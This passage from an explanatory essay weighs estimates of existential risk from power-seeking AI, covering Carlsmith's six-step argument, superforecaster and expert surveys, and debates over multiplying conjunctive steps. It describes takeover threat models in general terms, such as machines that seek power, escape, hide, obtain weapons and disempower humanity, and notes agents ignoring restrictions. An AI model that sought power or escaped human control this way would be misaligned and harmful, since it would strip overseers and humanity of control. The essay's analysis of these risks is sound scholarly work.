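| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
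| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

If we make it certain that people can build the systems and leave everything else alone, the result is

1 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%.

Certainty about feasibility adds less than three percentage points to Carlsmith's original 5.1% probability of catastrophe, because there is still a 92% chance that at least one of the later steps fails. Certainty about either of the steps he put at 40% would instead raise the 5.1% to 12.8%.

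The brain's existence isn't enough to justify even the smaller increase, because it shows only that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that people can build these systems affordably by 2070. The AI systems of 2026 are much better evidence of feasibility, and companies are already competing to build agents. Someone who now regards both feasibility and incentives as certain would get 9.9% by multiplying Carlsmith's other figures. But the same systems provide evidence about the later steps, such as how often agents ignore restrictions and how well people correct them, so those figures need revising too.

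Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and high values for each step, he got totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

His systems also differ somewhat from human-level AI. They needn't match people at everything, but they must beat the best humans at something that brings power. A large team of human-level machines might qualify, since he allows a system to consist of many smaller ones. But much of his concern is about agents far more intelligent than people, so some of his 5% comes from futures that the assumption of no further growth rules out. He also excludes misuse and any disaster that kills millions without disempowering everyone.

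### More confident in the machines, less worried about catastrophe

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people could build the systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make. Yet they put the overall probability of catastrophe at 1%, a fifth of his estimate. They disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after the systems were in use.

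Part of the difference is ethical. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a question Carlsmith regards as largely philosophical. But this disagreement doesn't explain most of the gap, because their figures still multiply to only about 0.5% if we replace their 40% with his 95%.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He found few of the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their forecasts about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, however. He had admitted in the original report that his friends and colleagues were mostly people who already worried about AI, which could have biased his estimate upward.

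The superforecasters' median figures for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. This can happen because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of each person's product. It may also mean that people judge a chain of steps differently when they have to consider each one separately.

### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it does. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that people who want to appear reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability that isn't far from 50%. Six steps at 50% give

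0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%,

and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. As an example of the mistake, he cites the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, by describing six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won it.

Silver's stages depended on one another. If Trump was a much better campaigner than Silver believed, he was likely to survive all of them, and each stage he survived was evidence that the next would be easier.

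A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is hard to control or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before we know which is true, every step has a probability of 50%, so someone who treated them as independent would calculate

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

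The correct answer is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%,

almost three times as much. Dependence can also lower the total. If a costly accident makes governments ban the most dangerous systems, then the accident makes a later takeover less likely.

Carlsmith's method allows for dependence between the steps, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them is therefore correct if the probabilities are. But it is hard to imagine how much we would have learned by the time those earlier steps had happened. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith wrote that he was thinking of revising his 40% for disempowerment, because if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, it might be likely to go further.

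He had also tried a version with only three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original result. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't determine his answer, because he already knew what the longer version gave.

Soares got about 77% from the three-step version and 69% from the six-step one, so splitting the argument into more steps lowered his answer. But that difference of eight percentage points is far smaller than his disagreement with Carlsmith, which must therefore be mostly about AI.

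Soares expects machines that could design microscopic weapons and kill everyone at once. He thinks few machines could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everybody, so he treats these two steps as nearly the same. This reasoning is much weaker for machines that never exceed human ability, and going from damage to disempowerment would still be a large step for them.

### Survival can be a chain too

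Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as the outcome that needs a long list of conditions, and gives an example in which survival needs several instead. In it, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but the example shows that moderate uncertainty about each condition can make catastrophe look either unlikely or likely, depending on which outcome is assumed to need all the conditions.

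Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He also points out that some predictions do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Whether to multiply them in a given argument depends on whether all its steps are necessary.

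In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, says he thinks Carlsmith's framing focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be trying to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A world that had only been lucky until 2070 would count as safe in Carlsmith's calculation, although it might still be in great danger.

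### One chain or many routes?

Other critics think warnings about AI make catastrophe look too likely because they depend on detailed stories. In these stories, a machine has to escape, hide, earn money and obtain a weapon, and every detail makes the story less probable. Carlsmith has some of this doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". Sotala accepts the criticism of single scenarios but answers that there are many routes to catastrophe and any one of them would be enough.

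Both sides can be right. Suppose a certain route has four steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The probability of the whole route is

0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

If there are five such routes, and they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)⁵ ≈ 28%.

Although each story is improbable, a catastrophe of some kind is not. Adding the five probabilities gives 31%, which is slightly too high because the sum double-counts cases in which two routes succeed.

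Real routes are not independent, however, since many of them begin in the same way. Suppose all five require people to build human-level machines and the main safeguards to fail, and each of these has a 50% chance. The chance of both is then 25%, and no number of additional routes can raise the total above that. If each route has two further steps of its own, the total is

0.25 × (1 − 0.75⁵) ≈ 19%.

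The routes may also succeed or fail together later on. If the same defences would stop either all five or none, the total probability falls back to 6.25%. Adding a sixth route therefore strengthens the case only if it could succeed where the others fail.

Some of the routes in the debate do differ in this way. Reliable alignment would prevent both an attack by a desperate AI and a patient takeover, but not misuse or gradual disempowerment. Sotala is right that we shouldn't judge the risk by the probability of a single story, but a long list of stories can contain far fewer separate dangers than it seems to.

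### Who has to prove what?

If nobody can agree on a probability, it matters which side has the burden of proof. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that anyone who accepts that AI could defeat humanity should already be worried, before considering why it might try. Very few things could end human civilisation if they tried. If people are about to create one, he thinks the burden should fall on those who say it wouldn't be dangerous.

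Civilisation has existed for thousands of years, so natural events that could destroy it must be rare. Karnofsky points out that we can learn little from this record about something that can plan and invent as people do, and could also outnumber them.

Karnofsky's rule about who should provide evidence is sensible. Governments already require drug companies to show that a new medicine is reasonably safe before selling it. But the rule doesn't tell us how probable a catastrophe is. It also applies only to someone who accepts premise 5 in its stronger form, that the machines could overpower humanity. A sceptic who thinks that machines without bodies or chip factories would lose can accept the rule and still not worry about a takeover.

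Chalmers wrote in 2010 that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion would make it worth thinking about what form one might take and how people could influence it. The same reasoning applies to human-level machines. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that they would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be eight million. This would easily justify paying some people to study the problem, even if it didn't justify banning the technology.

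Critics reply that arguments of this kind can justify almost anything. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal is almost sure this is a lie, but the mugger can raise the promised reward until even a minute chance of it seems worth the wallet. Likewise, anyone can imagine a disaster so large that its mere possibility seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Someone could equally imagine a plague that only advanced AI could cure and conclude that slowing AI down is too dangerous.

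The objection is a good one against someone who has shown only that a catastrophe is possible, but much weaker against someone with evidence for a probability of 1%. Most houses never burn down, yet it is reasonable to insure them. Critics can fairly ask where the 1% comes from, because an existence proof doesn't establish a probability.

### Should nearer harms come first?

Even a real risk competes with other problems for money and attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute, argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms from AI. It accepts that developers must eventually deal with existential risk if they want to build generally intelligent systems, but says there is plenty of time to do so. It cites a remark, attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, comparing worry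 about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

This advice depended on a forecast that now looks wrong. According to the July 2025 commentary, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. METR estimates that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic by late 2026. The claim that capable machines are remote is therefore no longer a good reason to put existential risk aside.

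There is still a case for giving nearer harms priority, because people can see them and measure whether a policy reduces them. Karnofsky, however, thinks speculative work on AI is worthwhile because of the scale of the possible disaster. He considers unemployment and propaganda caused by AI real concerns, but if they were the worst AI could do, he would probably go back to helping people in poor countries.

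Some work serves both purposes, so the choice is less stark in practice. Better computer security, for example, helps against both criminals and hostile machines. Brookings also supports continued research on misalignment in existing systems, and suggests it could provide clues to more distant dangers.

### What do experts expect?

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

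Another question in the survey assumed that machines would outperform people at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The rest gave less than 10%, even under that assumption.

The answers depend greatly on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question, asked of the audience before an event at Harvard University. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the question was worded slightly differently from the researchers' version.

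Forecasters disagree just as much. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that individual estimates of extinction from AI ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

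A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work on the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, so an average across all participants would mostly reflect how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

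Some more recent statements express more alarm. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), an estimate that covered the next ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). The AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). These people know the technology well, but the press reported their views because they were striking, so those views are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

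In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This preference doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone could support a slowdown because of a 2% risk or a 50% one.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models have probably learned from the same published surveys and arguments, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, but price is an imperfect measure of ability.

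### Does any survey isolate human-level machines?

None of these surveys has a question about a world in which individual machines never exceed human ability. The main question in the 2023 survey covers all future AI advances, including superintelligence. The question that assumes machines better than people at every task leaves open how much better they are. Kauk asked the models to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI. But his description of that option referred to "agents far more intelligent than humans", so those answers aren't about human-level machines.

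Most of the surveys also set a much higher threshold for harm than Sotala's ten million deaths. The main catastrophe question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concerns the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people. A terrible disaster that human-level machines could plausibly cause might therefore fall below these thresholds.

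We can't recover the missing estimate from the overall figures. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI and thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will level off at human ability. If all of the danger lay in that case, she would have to give catastrophe a probability of

0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 25%

in a world where machines levelled off. If all of it came from superintelligence, the figure would be zero. Her answer to the survey is consistent with both, and with everything in between.
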